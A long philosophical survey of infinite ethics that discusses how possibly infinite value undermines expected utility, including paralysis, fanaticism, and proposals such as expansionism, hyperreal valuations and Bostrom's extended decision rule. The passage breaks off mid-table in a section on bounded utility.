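# Infinite ethics and expected utility: what possible infinite value does to rational choice

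## How infinite value disrupts expected utility

Infinite ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes and choose between acts when the value at stake may be infinite. Meacham, in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, traces the problem to the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey in 1928, and dates serious work on it to 1960 among economists and 1976 among philosophers. Many of the economists wanted to weigh the interests of an endless line of future generations. Philosophers are also motivated by the possibility, raised by cosmology, that the universe contains infinitely many people. The problem comes from combining a rule for choosing under uncertainty with a view about what makes a world good, though the two fit together well in a finite world.

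### Expected utility and the sum of value

The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

Here A is the act, o runs over its possible outcomes, and U(o) is a number measuring how good each outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered is worth 5, being dry and free is worth 10, and getting wet is worth 0. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values are instead 4, 8 and 2, the outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected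 utility, 4.4 to 4. The rule therefore needs the distances between outcomes as well as their ranking, and infinite values make those distances hard to determine.

Aggregative consequentialism is the view that what matters about an act is the value of the resulting world, which is the sum of the values of its parts. Classical utilitarianism, which adds up pleasure and subtracts pain, is the best-known version. Philosophers call the parts that carry value "locations", which could be people, moments of experience, or regions of space and time. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, notes that the standard view adds value over the entire cosmos, uses ordinary arithmetic and maximises the expected total. One could change any of these assumptions separately.

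Adding up value person by person gives the same total as adding it day by day in a finite world, but in an infinite world the choice can change which outcome seems better. Carlsmith (2022), in *On infinite ethics*, describes an endless line of immortal people who all start out happy. The first person becomes sad forever on day one, the second on day two, and so on. On any day, finitely many people are sad and infinitely many are happy, yet each person is happy for only finitely many days and then sad for eternity. Carlsmith would judge by people's whole lives, and would rather live in the reverse world, where everyone starts out sad and one more person becomes happy forever each day.

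### Paralysis, fanaticism and undefined totals

Bostrom calls a world canonically infinite if, for some fixed positive number ε, it has infinitely many parts worth at least ε and infinitely many worth −ε or less. The minimum size matters because values that shrink fast enough cause no difficulty. For example, 1, −1, ½, −½, ¼, −¼ and so on add up to zero in any order.

In a canonically infinite world, the good parts add up to infinity, and so do the bad ones. As far as present physics goes, a person can add or remove only a finite amount of either, at least by causal means. Infinity plus or minus a finite number is still infinity, so neither total changes. All acts then come out morally equal, even causing a holocaust and preventing one, a result called infinitarian paralysis. Bostrom thinks this implication refutes any theory that has it. Switching to average welfare or giving extra weight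 to the worst off doesn't help, since human action can't change those measures in an infinite population either.

In a smaller example from Meacham, infinitely many babies have candy and a welfare of 2 each, and stealing from one baby lowers its welfare to 1. Total welfare is infinite before and after the theft, and it would still be infinite if the thief robbed every baby, so comparing totals misses the effects of large acts as well as small ones. The single theft doesn't worry Carlsmith much, because one can count what an act adds or takes away instead of the total it leaves behind, and the theft takes away exactly 1. This seems right for the single theft, but it leaves open how to compare outcomes that differ in infinitely many places.

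Fanaticism arises when an act changes the *chance* of an infinite good. It means preferring any chance of such a good, however small, to any finite good. A tiny probability times infinity is still infinity, which is more than the value of any finite good. Carlsmith imagines a world of universal misery and two buttons. The blue one is certain to bring a vast utopia lasting trillions of years. The red one brings an infinitely long utopia with a probability so small that no ordinary notation can express it. Expected utility favours red, and it would still favour red if the probability fell by another enormous factor, or if pressing red also tortured any finite number of kittens. The same would be true if the infinite prize were just one barely conscious, slightly happy lizard floating in space for eternity.

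Taken literally, the same arithmetic makes a 90 per cent chance of an infinite good no better than a one-in-a-billion chance, because both have infinite expected value. If every available act has some chance of producing that good, all of them tie, and the fanatic again has no basis for choosing between them.

Other worlds have no total welfare. Carlsmith gives the example of a world with infinitely many people at welfare +2 and infinitely many at −1. The sum depends on the order in which one adds them up.

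| Pattern, repeated forever | Running total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| +2, −1, −1 | 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, … | never settles |
| +2, −1 | 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 3, … | plus infinity |
| +2, −1, −1, −1 | 2, 1, 0, −1, 1, 0, −1, −2, … | minus infinity |

Each pattern eventually counts everybody, and there is no correct order in which to add people up, so U(o) is undefined for every canonically infinite world. One could impose an order by adding outwards through growing regions of space and time (expansionism), or replace ordinary infinity with the finer-grained hyperreal numbers, but each approach needs its own defence. An undefined U(o) is also worse for the formula than an infinite one, because if a world with undefined utility has any positive probability, the whole sum is undefined and the formula doesn't give even a fanatical recommendation.

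### Infinite expectations from finite prizes

All of these cases involve an infinite outcome. But a lottery, meaning a choice whose outcome is uncertain, can break the formula even when every possible outcome is finite. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, treat the two problems separately, though they point out that both are problems of ranking sums that don't converge.

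The oldest case is the St Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713. The player flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 2ⁿ units of utility if that takes n flips. The expected utility is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + …, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Yet the player always wins a finite amount, and three times out of four it is no more than 4. Denying that infinite prizes exist therefore does not solve the problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* stresses.

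In the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek published in 2004, the player wins 2ⁿ/n if n is odd and pays 2ⁿ/n if n is even. Summed in the order of the flips, the expected utility is 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …, which converges to about 0.69. Adding the same terms in a different order can give any other number, or infinity in either direction. Nover and Hájek imagine the payoffs written on a stack of cards that somebody drops and picks up in a new order. This changes the sum, though it surely doesn't change the game. A bounded utility function, which has a finite maximum and minimum, would give both games a definite finite value.

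Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that real choices may have this structure. If the evidence supports a probability distribution like Pasadena's over the total value of the future, then no option has a defined expected value, and expected value theory by itself cannot rank the options. One of his arguments is that somebody might someday play a Pasadena game for moral stakes, and any non-zero probability of that makes the expected value undefined. He doubts this step, since people may know that no such game will take place, and finds a second argument more compelling. He also thinks a strong enough extension of expected value theory could still compare the options.

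### Whether the world is infinite

Bostrom's argument also needs only a non-zero probability. Suppose someone assigns probability p to the world being canonically infinite. The expected amount of good is then p × ∞ plus a finite amount, which is infinite for every p above zero, whatever the person does. The expected amount of bad is infinite for the same reason. Setting p to exactly zero would avoid this result, but Carlsmith objects that someone who did so could never count anything as evidence of an infinite world.

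The argument resembles Pascal's wager, in which the prize is an eternity in heaven. Someone who declines Pascal's bet can say that, on reflection, they don't value heaven infinitely. Bostrom thinks an aggregative consequentialist can't give the same reply here, because the infinite value of an infinite world follows from adding up the value of its parts.

Bostrom goes further and says that the world is *probably* infinite. He reasoned in 2011 that space is infinite if its geometry is flat or open (negatively curved), and that the data favoured one or the other. He also reasoned that infinitely many planets, each with some chance of producing intelligent life, would almost certainly produce infinitely many people. He adds in a note that this assumes space has the simplest topology, or overall shape.

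Much depends on that condition. Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026), in *The Topology of the Universe*, call it a long-standing misconception that measuring curvature can settle whether space is infinite. Flat space can close up on itself, like a video-game screen where anything that leaves on the right comes back on the left, and so can negatively curved space. In a closed-up universe, light could reach an observer by several routes, so astronomers have looked for matching circles in the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light they can see, but have found none. The searches imply that any loop through the Earth's position is at least about 98.5 per cent as long as the diameter of the sphere from which that light comes. Shorter loops could still exist elsewhere, and Copi and colleagues conclude that the data exclude only some topologies, sizes and observer positions.

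The curvature itself is also unsettled. In *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe*, Turner, Dhawan and colleagues (2026) combined distances to exploding stars with measurements of the universe's expansion rate. Their main results mildly favour an open universe, with flat space about two standard deviations away. When they left out the nearer stars, the preference weakened, and in one of their three samples it reversed. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), which uses a large survey of galaxies and quasars, finds a similar preference for an open universe but treats it as consistent with flatness. Data from the Planck satellite alone had favoured a closed and therefore finite space, but *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) describes Planck as the historical outlier and finds no robust sign of curvature in most measurements of the later universe.

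Even a finite space could have infinitely many inhabitants if time is endless. Tarsney and Wilkinson note that on some versions of the leading cosmological model, the universe lasts forever in a state where random fluctuations can still produce life. Over that time, even an extremely improbable event happens infinitely often. All this supports a substantial credence in an infinite world. It doesn't show that the world is probably infinite, as Bostrom claims, but his argument doesn't need that stronger claim.

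### Pareto against neutrality

Perhaps we could give up on totals and only say which infinite worlds are better than others. Two principles for doing this seem safe, but Carlsmith shows that they contradict each other, adapting an example that Luc Van Liedekerke published in 1995. Under Pareto, if two worlds contain the same locations and one is better at some and worse at none, it is the better world. Under Neutrality, two worlds are equally good if their locations can be paired one to one with equal welfare in each pair. To see the contradiction, we can number the people 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write 1 for a good life and 0 for a life at zero welfare.

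| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A (every fourth life good) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | … |
| World B (every second life good) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |

1. Persons 3, 7, 11 and so on are better off in B, and nobody is worse off. By Pareto, B is better.
2. Pair the good lives of A with the good lives of B in order: person 1 with 1, 5 with 3, 9 with 5. Do the same with the lives at zero: 2 with 2, 3 with 4, 4 with 6. Neither list runs out, so everyone in each world gets exactly one partner at the same welfare.
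3. By neutrality, A and B are equally good. But B cannot be both better than A and equally good.

In another of Carlsmith's cases, there is one person for every integer, and each person's welfare equals their number. If everyone's welfare rises by 1, the new world is better under Pareto, but it is equally good under neutrality because it has the same welfare levels, with each person moved along one place.

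Carlsmith's impression is that most people drop neutrality, since a principle that is indifferent to helping infinitely many people with no downside no longer serves its purpose. He also sees the appeal of keeping it. A third possible world with the same pattern of whole-number welfare but entirely different people seems exactly as good as both the original world and the improved one. It can't be, under Pareto, because the improved world is better than the original.

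The contradiction depends on rearranging infinitely many people. In a population of 100, the two patterns have 25 and 50 good lives, so no rearrangement can turn one into the other. Even in an infinite world, rearranging welfare levels among finitely many people leaves their total unchanged, so nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and Pareto favors neither arrangement. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete and consistent ranking of infinite worlds can satisfy both Pareto and neutrality about these finite rearrangements.

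Greinecker and Nielsen (2025) prove in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* that a ranking can respect finite neutrality and still leave ties only between worlds that finite rearrangements turn into one another. William Zame had argued in 2007 that any such ranking must leave a great many pairs without a strict verdict. Greinecker and Nielsen group the worlds that can be rearranged into one another into classes, rank one class above another where Pareto requires it, and then extend this partial ranking to every pair of classes. If the welfare of each generation in two worlds were set by coin toss, the ranking would put one world strictly above the other with probability 1.

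The proof shows that a ranking exists, but nobody can use the ranking to decide anything. The proof's last step relies on the axiom of choice, which guarantees an extension without specifying one. Zame and others have shown that weaker axioms, though sufficient for most working mathematics, cannot establish that such rankings exist. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no assignment of ordinary numbers to worlds can represent such a ranking, and the expected utility formula needs a number for each outcome.

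Weakening Pareto makes a numerical measure of welfare possible again in some cases. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, require one world to rank above another only when nobody is worse off and all but finitely many people are better off. World B no longer has to rank above world A, since half the people in it are at zero in both worlds. Under this rule, a numerical measure can give the same value to worlds that differ only in who has which welfare level, even when infinitely many people are rearranged. This works provided that the possible welfare levels contain no subset ordered like the whole numbers, running endlessly both up and down. The condition excludes Carlsmith's whole-number world and any continuous range of welfare, however narrow, because both contain such a subset.

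Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, keep Pareto and weaken neutrality instead. They require only that relabelling the people in two worlds *in the same way* never changes how the two compare. As a result, some worlds are incomparable. Suppose one infinite group has good lives in one world, and a separate infinite group has them in another. Swapping the groups turns each world into the other, so neither can be better. If the worlds were equal, removing one person's good life from the first would make it worse than the second, by Pareto. But the people who still have good lives can also swap places with the second group, so neither of these worlds can be better either.

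## Extending the arithmetic to compare infinite worlds

Some infinite worlds are easy to compare even though their total values are not. Suppose someone can rescue either one person or five others, in a universe that also contains infinitely many good lives. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, writes 1 for a life that continues and 0 for a life that ends.

| Person | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | … |
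|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save one | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Save five | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

Saving one person and saving five both result in worlds with infinite total welfare. These worlds differ only in the first six people, whose welfare adds up to 1 in the first world and 5 in the second, so saving five is better. This is the strongest reason to keep aggregation and replace only the summing of each world's total welfare, because we can compare the worlds by adding and subtracting value without using either total.

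The general rule, additivity, takes the difference in value between two worlds at each location and adds up the differences. If the sum is positive regardless of the order of addition, the first world is better. Lauwers and Vallentyne, who defend Pareto against neutrality in *Infinite Utilitarianism* (2004), showed that this rule follows from three modest principles: Pareto, the principle that only differences in value at each location matter, and the principle that worlds with finite totals compare in the ordinary way. But additivity can't rank two worlds when the sum of the differences depends on the order, so most proposals specify an order.

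### Growing regions

Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan made the best-known proposal in 1997. They compare two worlds' total value inside a bounded region of space and time as it expands at the same rate in every direction. One world is better if, wherever the region starts, its total eventually stays ahead of the other's by more than some fixed positive amount. This excludes leads that shrink toward zero, such as 1, ½, ¼ and so on.

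Bostrom illustrates the idea with a person who has always existed and always will. In one world this person's daily welfare alternates between 3 and 2, and in another between 4 and 0. Each world is better on infinitely many days, but any stretch of four or more days contains more welfare in the first world (10 against 8 for four days), so the first world is better.

The rule needs locations with a natural order. Regions of space and time have one, because getting from one to another means passing through those in between. People have no such order, and Carlsmith points out in *On infinite ethics* that they could be listed by height or by their passion for Voltaire. So expansionists have to track where value is rather than who has it. Bostrom imagines a hotel with infinitely many rooms and one guest in each. If the welfare levels along the corridor repeat 1, 1, 0 forever, the hotel ranks above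 one where they repeat 1, 0, 0. Yet the guests could turn one pattern into the other by swapping rooms, without changing anyone's welfare. Bostrom thinks this conflicts with the spirit of utilitarianism, though he allows that it might be a tolerable concession, since it makes no difference in finite worlds.

Some pairs of worlds are also unranked. Carlsmith describes a line with −1 at every location to the left, 100 at one location in the middle and 1 at every location to the right. The total for a region that starts at the 100 is always positive, but the total for one that starts far enough to the left stays negative however large the region grows. The rule therefore can't rank this world against one with 0 everywhere.

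Bostrom's deeper objection would apply even to a complete ranking of worlds. As the umbrella example showed, expected utility depends on how much better one outcome is than another, and a ranking gives only their order. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to recover the size of these differences from a person's preferences between gambles, but nobody knows how to rank gambles over infinite worlds.

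### Putting numbers on infinite worlds

One way to measure how far apart worlds are in value is to use value density, the average value per unit of space and time. Bostrom draws a sphere around some point, divides the value inside it by the sphere's size, and lets the sphere grow. If the result approaches the same number whatever the starting point, that number can stand for the world's value in the expected utility formula. In the example of the everlasting person, the densities are 2.5 and 2.

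Density, like other averages, is insensitive to finite changes, so the paralysis returns for ordinary acts. It also doesn't distinguish a small world from a large one with the same average. An aggregationist would have to rank every infinite world of positive density above every finite world, which brings back fanaticism. Many worlds where value is unevenly distributed also have no defined density.

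The hyperreal numbers allow finer distinctions because they obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. If ω (omega) is an infinite hyperreal, ω + 1 is larger than ω, and 2ω is twice as large as ω. Mathematicians can build hyperreals from infinite sequences of ordinary numbers. Bostrom assigns a value to a world by treating the sequence of its running totals as a single hyperreal number.

| World | Running totals | Value |
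|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | ω |
| 1, 3, 1, 1, … | 1, 4, 5, 6, … | ω + 2 |
| 1, 4, 1, 1, … | 1, 5, 6, 7, … | ω + 3 |

The running totals are essential. Using the welfare levels themselves would give all three worlds the same value, because two sequences that differ in only finitely many places represent the same hyperreal.

Suppose that one act is certain to produce the world worth ω + 2. A second act produces the world worth ω with probability p, and otherwise the world worth ω + 3. The second act's expected value is pω + (1 − p)(ω + 3), which simplifies to ω + 3(1 − p). The second act is therefore better when 3(1 − p) is more than 2, which means p is below 1/3. With ordinary infinity, the two acts would tie at every value of p.

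Two sequences can each be ahead in infinitely many places, which makes it hard to decide which is larger. Mathematicians settle this with an ultrafilter, a rule that classes some sets of positions as "large". *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) sets out the conditions. Any set that omits only finitely many positions is large. For every set, either it or its complement is large, but not both. Any set that contains a large set is large, and so is the overlap of two large sets. One hyperreal is greater than another if its sequence is ahead on a large set of positions. Many ultrafilters meet these conditions, and nobody can fully specify one.

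The choice of ultrafilter can change the ranking. Bostrom compares an empty world with one whose values repeat 1, −2, 1 forever. The second world's running totals repeat 1, −1, 0, so they equal 1 at positions 1, 4, 7 and so on, −1 at the positions just after those, and 0 at the rest. Exactly one of these three sets of positions is large, and the conditions on an ultrafilter don't determine which. The second world can therefore be better than, worse than or exactly as good as the empty one. Carlsmith gives another example, the world 2, 2, −2, 2, −2, …, which can be worth either two or four times as much as a single life at 1.

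Bostrom suggests that a defender could welcome the indeterminacy, since our intuitions about such worlds are indeterminate too. Ord, who first suggested the hyperreal approach to Bostrom in 2004, now develops this reply. He counts a comparison as true only if it holds on every ultrafilter. The sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … equals either −ω/2 or ω/2 + ½, depending on the ultrafilter, so it is indeterminate whether the sum is positive. But adding 7 to any one term raises the sum by exactly 7 on every ultrafilter. So someone could know how much an act improves such a world without knowing whether the world is good.

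I think this answers the charge of arbitrariness well, but it means the approach can't rank everything, as it had seemed to. Ord shows that his ranking of endless streams then matches an older rule, which says one stream is better than another if its running total eventually stays ahead. He adds magnitudes to this rule, so a 90 per cent chance of ω is worth 0.9ω, far more than a one-in-a-billion chance of it, and infinite prizes no longer tie. The ranking also respects Pareto and is indifferent to finite rearrangements.

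Ord acknowledges most of the remaining objections. The theory is still fanatical, and he doesn't see how to apply it to an unordered set of people. In space it needs a privileged starting point, which physics doesn't supply, and the choice of starting point can change the sign of the total. In Bostrom's example of a line of values …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …, counting outwards from the −1 gives −2ω + 1, while counting outwards from the 1 gives 2ω − 1.

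The order of addition also matters for lotteries. Adding up the St Petersburg game's expected utility by the number of flips gives ω, but adding it up by whole-number utility levels gives only about log₂ ω. Either value is more than any prize the game can pay. Ord's best guess is that we should give up the principle that a gamble can't be worth more than every one of its possible outcomes.

### Comparing acts without totals

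Arntzenius (2014), in *Utilitarianism, decision theory and eternity*, applies probabilities before comparing worlds, so he doesn't need to assign a number to a whole world. He calculates the expected value of each act at each location, then treats the resulting pattern of expected values as if it were a world and applies the growing-region rule to it. Carlsmith gives an example in which a fair coin decides the outcome of each act.

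| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1, heads | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Act 1, tails | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
| **Act 1, expected** | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | … |
| Act 2, heads | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | … |
| Act 2, tails | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | … |
| **Act 2, expected** | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | … |

If we add the values from left to right, act 1 is ahead through the first two locations. Act 2 overtakes it at the third, with a total of 6 to act 1's 4.5, and its lead keeps growing. Act 2 is therefore better, although neither act has a finite expected total.

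Meacham objects that the growing-region rule rewards crowding. Suppose infinitely many people need somewhere to live. They could each have a cube of space one metre across and a miserable life worth 1/1000, or a cube one kilometre across and an idyllic life worth 1,000. Everyone would be a million times better off with the larger cube. But a cubic kilometre holds a billion small cubes, and the lives in them have a combined value of a million, so Arntzenius's rule requires the crowded world.

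Meacham instead compares what each person, or each moment of happiness, contributes under the two acts. His method takes the difference in expected value between each contribution under one act and its counterpart under the other, then adds the differences directly. A person who would exist under only one act counts as zero under the other. An act is wrong if some alternative comes out better whatever order the differences are added in. This gives the right answer about the cubes, since every difference favours the larger ones.

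Meacham's rule permits a lot, however. Suppose there is a person for every whole number, positive and negative. One act gives 9 to everyone with a positive number and nothing to the rest, while the other gives 1 to everybody. The first act therefore gives 8 more than the second to each person with a positive number, and 1 less to everyone else. If we add these differences by alternating between the two groups, the sum grows without limit, but if we take ten losses for every gain, it falls without limit. Meacham's rule permits both acts, and would still permit both if the 9 were 1.1. Arntzenius's rule favours the unequal distribution when the figure is 9 and the equal one when it is 1.1. Meacham replies that our intuitions here assume the two groups are equally large, and that this assumption may be unreliable for infinite groups.

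Wilkinson objects to any method that starts with expected values at each location. In his example, humanity can adopt an energy source that brings benefits for a limited time and then pollution that does harm forever. People come in successive groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Only one group benefits, and each of its members gains 2. It is the first group with probability ½, the second with probability ¼, and so on. Earlier groups are unaffected, and every later group loses 1 in total, shared equally among its members.

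However this turns out, the gain is finite and the loss is infinite, yet everybody's expected change is positive. The first person's expected gain is 1. Each member of the second group has a ¼ chance of gaining 2 and a ½ chance of losing ½, which is an expected gain of ¼. Each member of the third group has an expected gain of 1/16. Adding up these expectations therefore favours an act that is certain to make the world worse.

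Wilkinson would instead choose one world as a baseline, add up how much each outcome differs from it, and only then take the expectation. If the baseline is the world without the energy source, every outcome of adopting it comes to minus infinity, so adopting it is clearly worse. He admits that some people may care more about improving every individual's prospects. I find his verdict more convincing, because the point of these rules is to bring about better worlds. But the two methods conflict here only because there are infinitely many possible outcomes. If only the first hundred groups could be lucky, the expected changes would also add up to minus infinity, and the methods would agree. Meacham sets aside lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, so the example limits how far his rule can be extended but doesn't count against it in the cases it was meant for.

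### People, places and mismatched worlds

Even Pareto can produce opposite rankings depending on whether the locations are people or times. Carlsmith adapts a case from Arntzenius in which Alice lives in a room, then Bob, then Cindy, and so on forever. Each of them could live for 100 happy years or for 1,000 slightly less happy ones. The longer lives are better overall for each person but worse at every time. Carlsmith gives priority to people over times, as he does in the case of the immortals who become sad one by one.

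Two further cases show the drawbacks of ranking worlds by their places. In the first, infinitely many happy planets stand in a line, too far apart to interact. Pulling them all an inch closer together puts slightly more happiness in each stretch of the line. As the region grows, that gain eventually exceeds any finite loss, so under expansionism the move is worth any finite number of hellish worlds. Carlsmith points out that nobody on the planets would notice the move.

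The second case comes from Amanda Askell's 2018 thesis. The same infinite population could live on a chain of Balmy islands, where three people in four are happy, or on Blustery ones, where three in four are sad. Expansionism ranks Balmy higher. But Askell arranges the residents so that an infinite group is better off in Blustery and nobody is worse off. This is possible only because people live in different places in the two worlds, with happy people packed more densely in Balmy. I think the planets case is the stronger objection, since many people would also rank Balmy higher until they learned who lived where.

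Jonsson's *Infinite utility* (2021) treats the choice of locations as a problem that any such theory must solve, because the theory's verdicts usually depend on that choice. Torbjörn Tännsjö chooses points in time, but Vallentyne, John Broome, Bostrom and Askell reject that choice.

Wilkinson (2021) defends comparing worlds by places and times rather than by people. He accepts that this gives counterintuitive verdicts about imaginary planets, but argues that Pareto for people is worse because it gives no verdict in far too many of the choices people actually face. His argument assumes that a ranking should treat two pairs of worlds alike if they have the same qualitative features, whoever lives in them. Goodman and Lederman's incomparable worlds rest on a similar requirement. Wilkinson's view is still impartial in one sense, since swapping the values at any two positions leaves a world equally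 good.

Counting by place also requires matching the places in one world with those in another, and different matchings give different verdicts. Carlsmith asks how to match two worlds. In the first, an immortal person whose daily welfare runs …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, … walks from hell to heaven in a finite space. The second is an infinite space that lasts a single day and contains a line of people at those same levels.

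Wilkinson replies that nobody will ever face that choice. The worlds an agent can bring about share the same past, so one can identify any future position by its distance from four past points. The field at Runnymede in 1215, for instance, is the same place whatever anyone does now. This works if the agent knows what kind of space and time the past occupied. But an agent can be unsure of that, and then positions may not match even across the possible outcomes of a single act.

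Meacham shows that this uncertainty can matter. Infinitely many babies stand in a line, each with a welfare of 2, and stealing all their candy would lower everyone to 1. The agent doesn't know whether spacetime is Newtonian or relativistic, and thinks it is Newtonian with probability 0.9 if the babies keep their candy and 0.5 if they don't. Because the two structures have no common measure of distance, the region might grow by one baby per step in Newtonian spacetime and ten per step in relativistic spacetime. After i steps, the expected value of leaving the babies alone is then 0.9 × 2i + 0.1 × 20i, or 3.8i, and that of stealing the candy is 0.5i + 0.5 × 10i, or 5.5i. With other rates of growth, leaving them alone has the higher expected value, so this extension of Arntzenius's rule permits the theft.

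Carlsmith gives an example with two kinds of world, A and B, whose locations can't be matched. One lottery gives a 99 per cent chance of an A world with −1 everywhere and a 1 per cent chance of a B world with 2 everywhere. The other gives a 99 per cent chance of an A world with 2 everywhere and a 1 per cent chance of a B world with −1 everywhere. The second looks much better, but Arntzenius's method can't combine A and B into one pattern of expected values. Meacham's rule doesn't need to match locations, but if different people live in A and B, it permits either choice. Choosing the second lottery raises each A person's expected value by 2.97 and lowers each B person's by 0.03. Because there are infinitely many of both, the sum of these changes depends on the order in which they are added.

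## Giving infinite value priority, ignoring it or bounding utility

Even a complete ranking of infinite worlds would not settle how much weight to give a small chance of infinite value against finite goods. One could give infinite possibilities absolute priority, ignore them, or bound utility so that they cannot dominate.

### Priority for infinite value

Bostrom's extended decision rule gives infinite value strict priority. An act's score is the probability that the world contains infinite good and only finite bad, minus the probability that it contains infinite bad and only finite good, given that the act is performed. The right act has the highest score. If several acts tie, the right one is whichever of them has the highest expected value on the assumption that the world is finite. For example, if one act brings a 3 per cent chance of infinite good and a 1 per cent chance of infinite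 bad, and another brings chances of 5 and 4 per cent, the first act scores 2 percentage points and the second scores 1. The first is therefore right, however bad its finite consequences are.

The rule avoids paralysis because canonically infinite worlds, which contain infinite amounts of both good and bad, count on neither side. Feeding the starving is no better than genocide in a canonically infinite world, but it is better in a finite one, so anyone who thinks the world might be finite has a reason to prefer it. The rule also favours a 90 per cent chance of infinite good over a one-in-a-billion chance. Bostrom thinks it respects the spirit of aggregative consequentialism better than the alternatives do, but he finds it disturbing that the wrongness of genocide could depend on a slim chance that the universe is finite.

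The rule is also fanatical. In the button case from *On infinite ethics*, it requires pressing the red button, which offers a slightly better chance of infinite good. The blue button guarantees a utopia, but its value is finite, and finite value matters only in a tie. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) gives a more realistic case. A donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that are certain to prevent one death from malaria, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. The extended decision rule favours the research, and would still favour it if the bednets saved a billion people.

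Some verdicts of Bostrom's rule should trouble even a fanatic. Carlsmith describes a heaven where infinitely many people live in bliss forever, except that each gets a speck in the eye once. In his hell, infinitely many people are tortured forever, but each gets to lick a lollipop once. Both worlds contain infinite good and infinite bad, so the rule ignores them. Under the rule, we should therefore give up this heaven for a near-certainty of this hell, if the gamble carried any chance of a slightly happy lizard floating in space for eternity. Carlsmith, who discusses the trade as a problem for a closely related view, considers it worse than fanaticism. The trade sacrifices infinite good as well as finite good, so the importance of infinite value can't justify it.

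Defenders of the rule might say that far-fetched infinite possibilities cancel out. Perhaps some deity would reward genocide with infinite good, but another might punish it with infinite bad, and we have no evidence about which is likelier. Finite considerations would then decide. Bostrom replies that the probabilities would have to match exactly, which would be almost miraculous given that they depend on judgements of simplicity, loose analogies, what various authorities say, and hunches. If they don't match, the rule requires us to act on the difference, however small. An act could then be obligatory because of a hunch, which seems even worse than sacrificing finite goods for a well-supported chance of an infinite one. Bostrom does allow that the likeliest infinite scenarios might happen to favour ordinary morality.

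### Ignoring infinite possibilities

The causal rule counts only the changes an act causes, much as Carlsmith does with the stolen candy. Suppose people at welfare 1 and −1 alternate forever along a line, and somebody can raise one person from 1 to 2. The total is undefined with or without the act, but the change is worth exactly 1, so the act is right under this rule. An aggregative consequentialist who adopts the rule has to accept that people ought to do good even when this doesn't increase the total value of the world.

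Current physics seems to make the rule safe. Nothing we do can have effects that travel faster than light, and the region we can affect probably contains finitely many lives. But a reasonable person should give some probability to this being wrong. If p is the probability that an act affects infinitely many people, each by at least some fixed amount, then the act's expected effect is

(1 − p) × (a finite change) + p × (an infinite or undefined change).

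As with the chance of an infinite world, any p above zero brings back fanaticism or leaves the expected effect undefined. One critic, replying to *On infinite ethics*, argues that most changes to physics have tightened the limits on what we can do. That is a reason to lower p, but not to set it to zero.

One could instead count only effects that travel no faster than light, even if physics allows faster ones. Bostrom objects that if we came to think faster-than-light effects were likely, ignoring them would surely be wrong. He adds that in some cosmologies, such as an infinite universe that cycles endlessly, even effects no faster than light could reach infinitely many people.

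Ignoring all probabilities below some very small threshold doesn't help much either. The threshold has to be low enough that we still worry about nuclear accidents. But an infinite world is more likely than a meltdown at any particular reactor, so we would have to consider that possibility too.

A more direct approach is to disregard every world with infinite value, however probable, and maximise expected value over the rest. Bostrom thinks this would match most of our intuitions about what to do, since we formed them without thinking about infinite values. He objects to it with a case called the Research Council, in which a council must choose between two groups of physicists. The Oxford group wants to study a theory on which the world is canonically infinite, and the Cambridge group wants to study one on which it is finite. Funding a true theory does more good than funding a false one,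 and on ordinary grounds the Oxford proposal is slightly stronger. But a council that disregards infinite worlds ignores every possibility in which the Oxford theory is true, so it funds Cambridge.

This objection is serious because research councils do face such choices. The same council would also keep treating the universe as finite no matter how much contrary evidence it received. Carlsmith accepts that ethics needn't cover every absurd possibility, such as the universe being a square circle, but infinite worlds aren't absurd, since respectable physical theories imply them.

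The distortion is smaller if we combine this approach with the causal rule and ignore only the possibility of *causing* infinite changes. The council could then fund Oxford, because the council's own effect would be finite even in an infinite universe. Bostrom acknowledges the improvement but regards the combination as ad hoc. The combination also gives the wrong answer whenever someone really could cause an infinite change.

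### Bounding utility

A bounded utility function keeps outcomes of infinite value in the calculation but limits their influence. One example is u(W) = W/(W + 100), where W is the world's total welfare, assumed to be nonnegative.

| Total welfare W | 0 | 100 | 900 | 9,900 | infinite |
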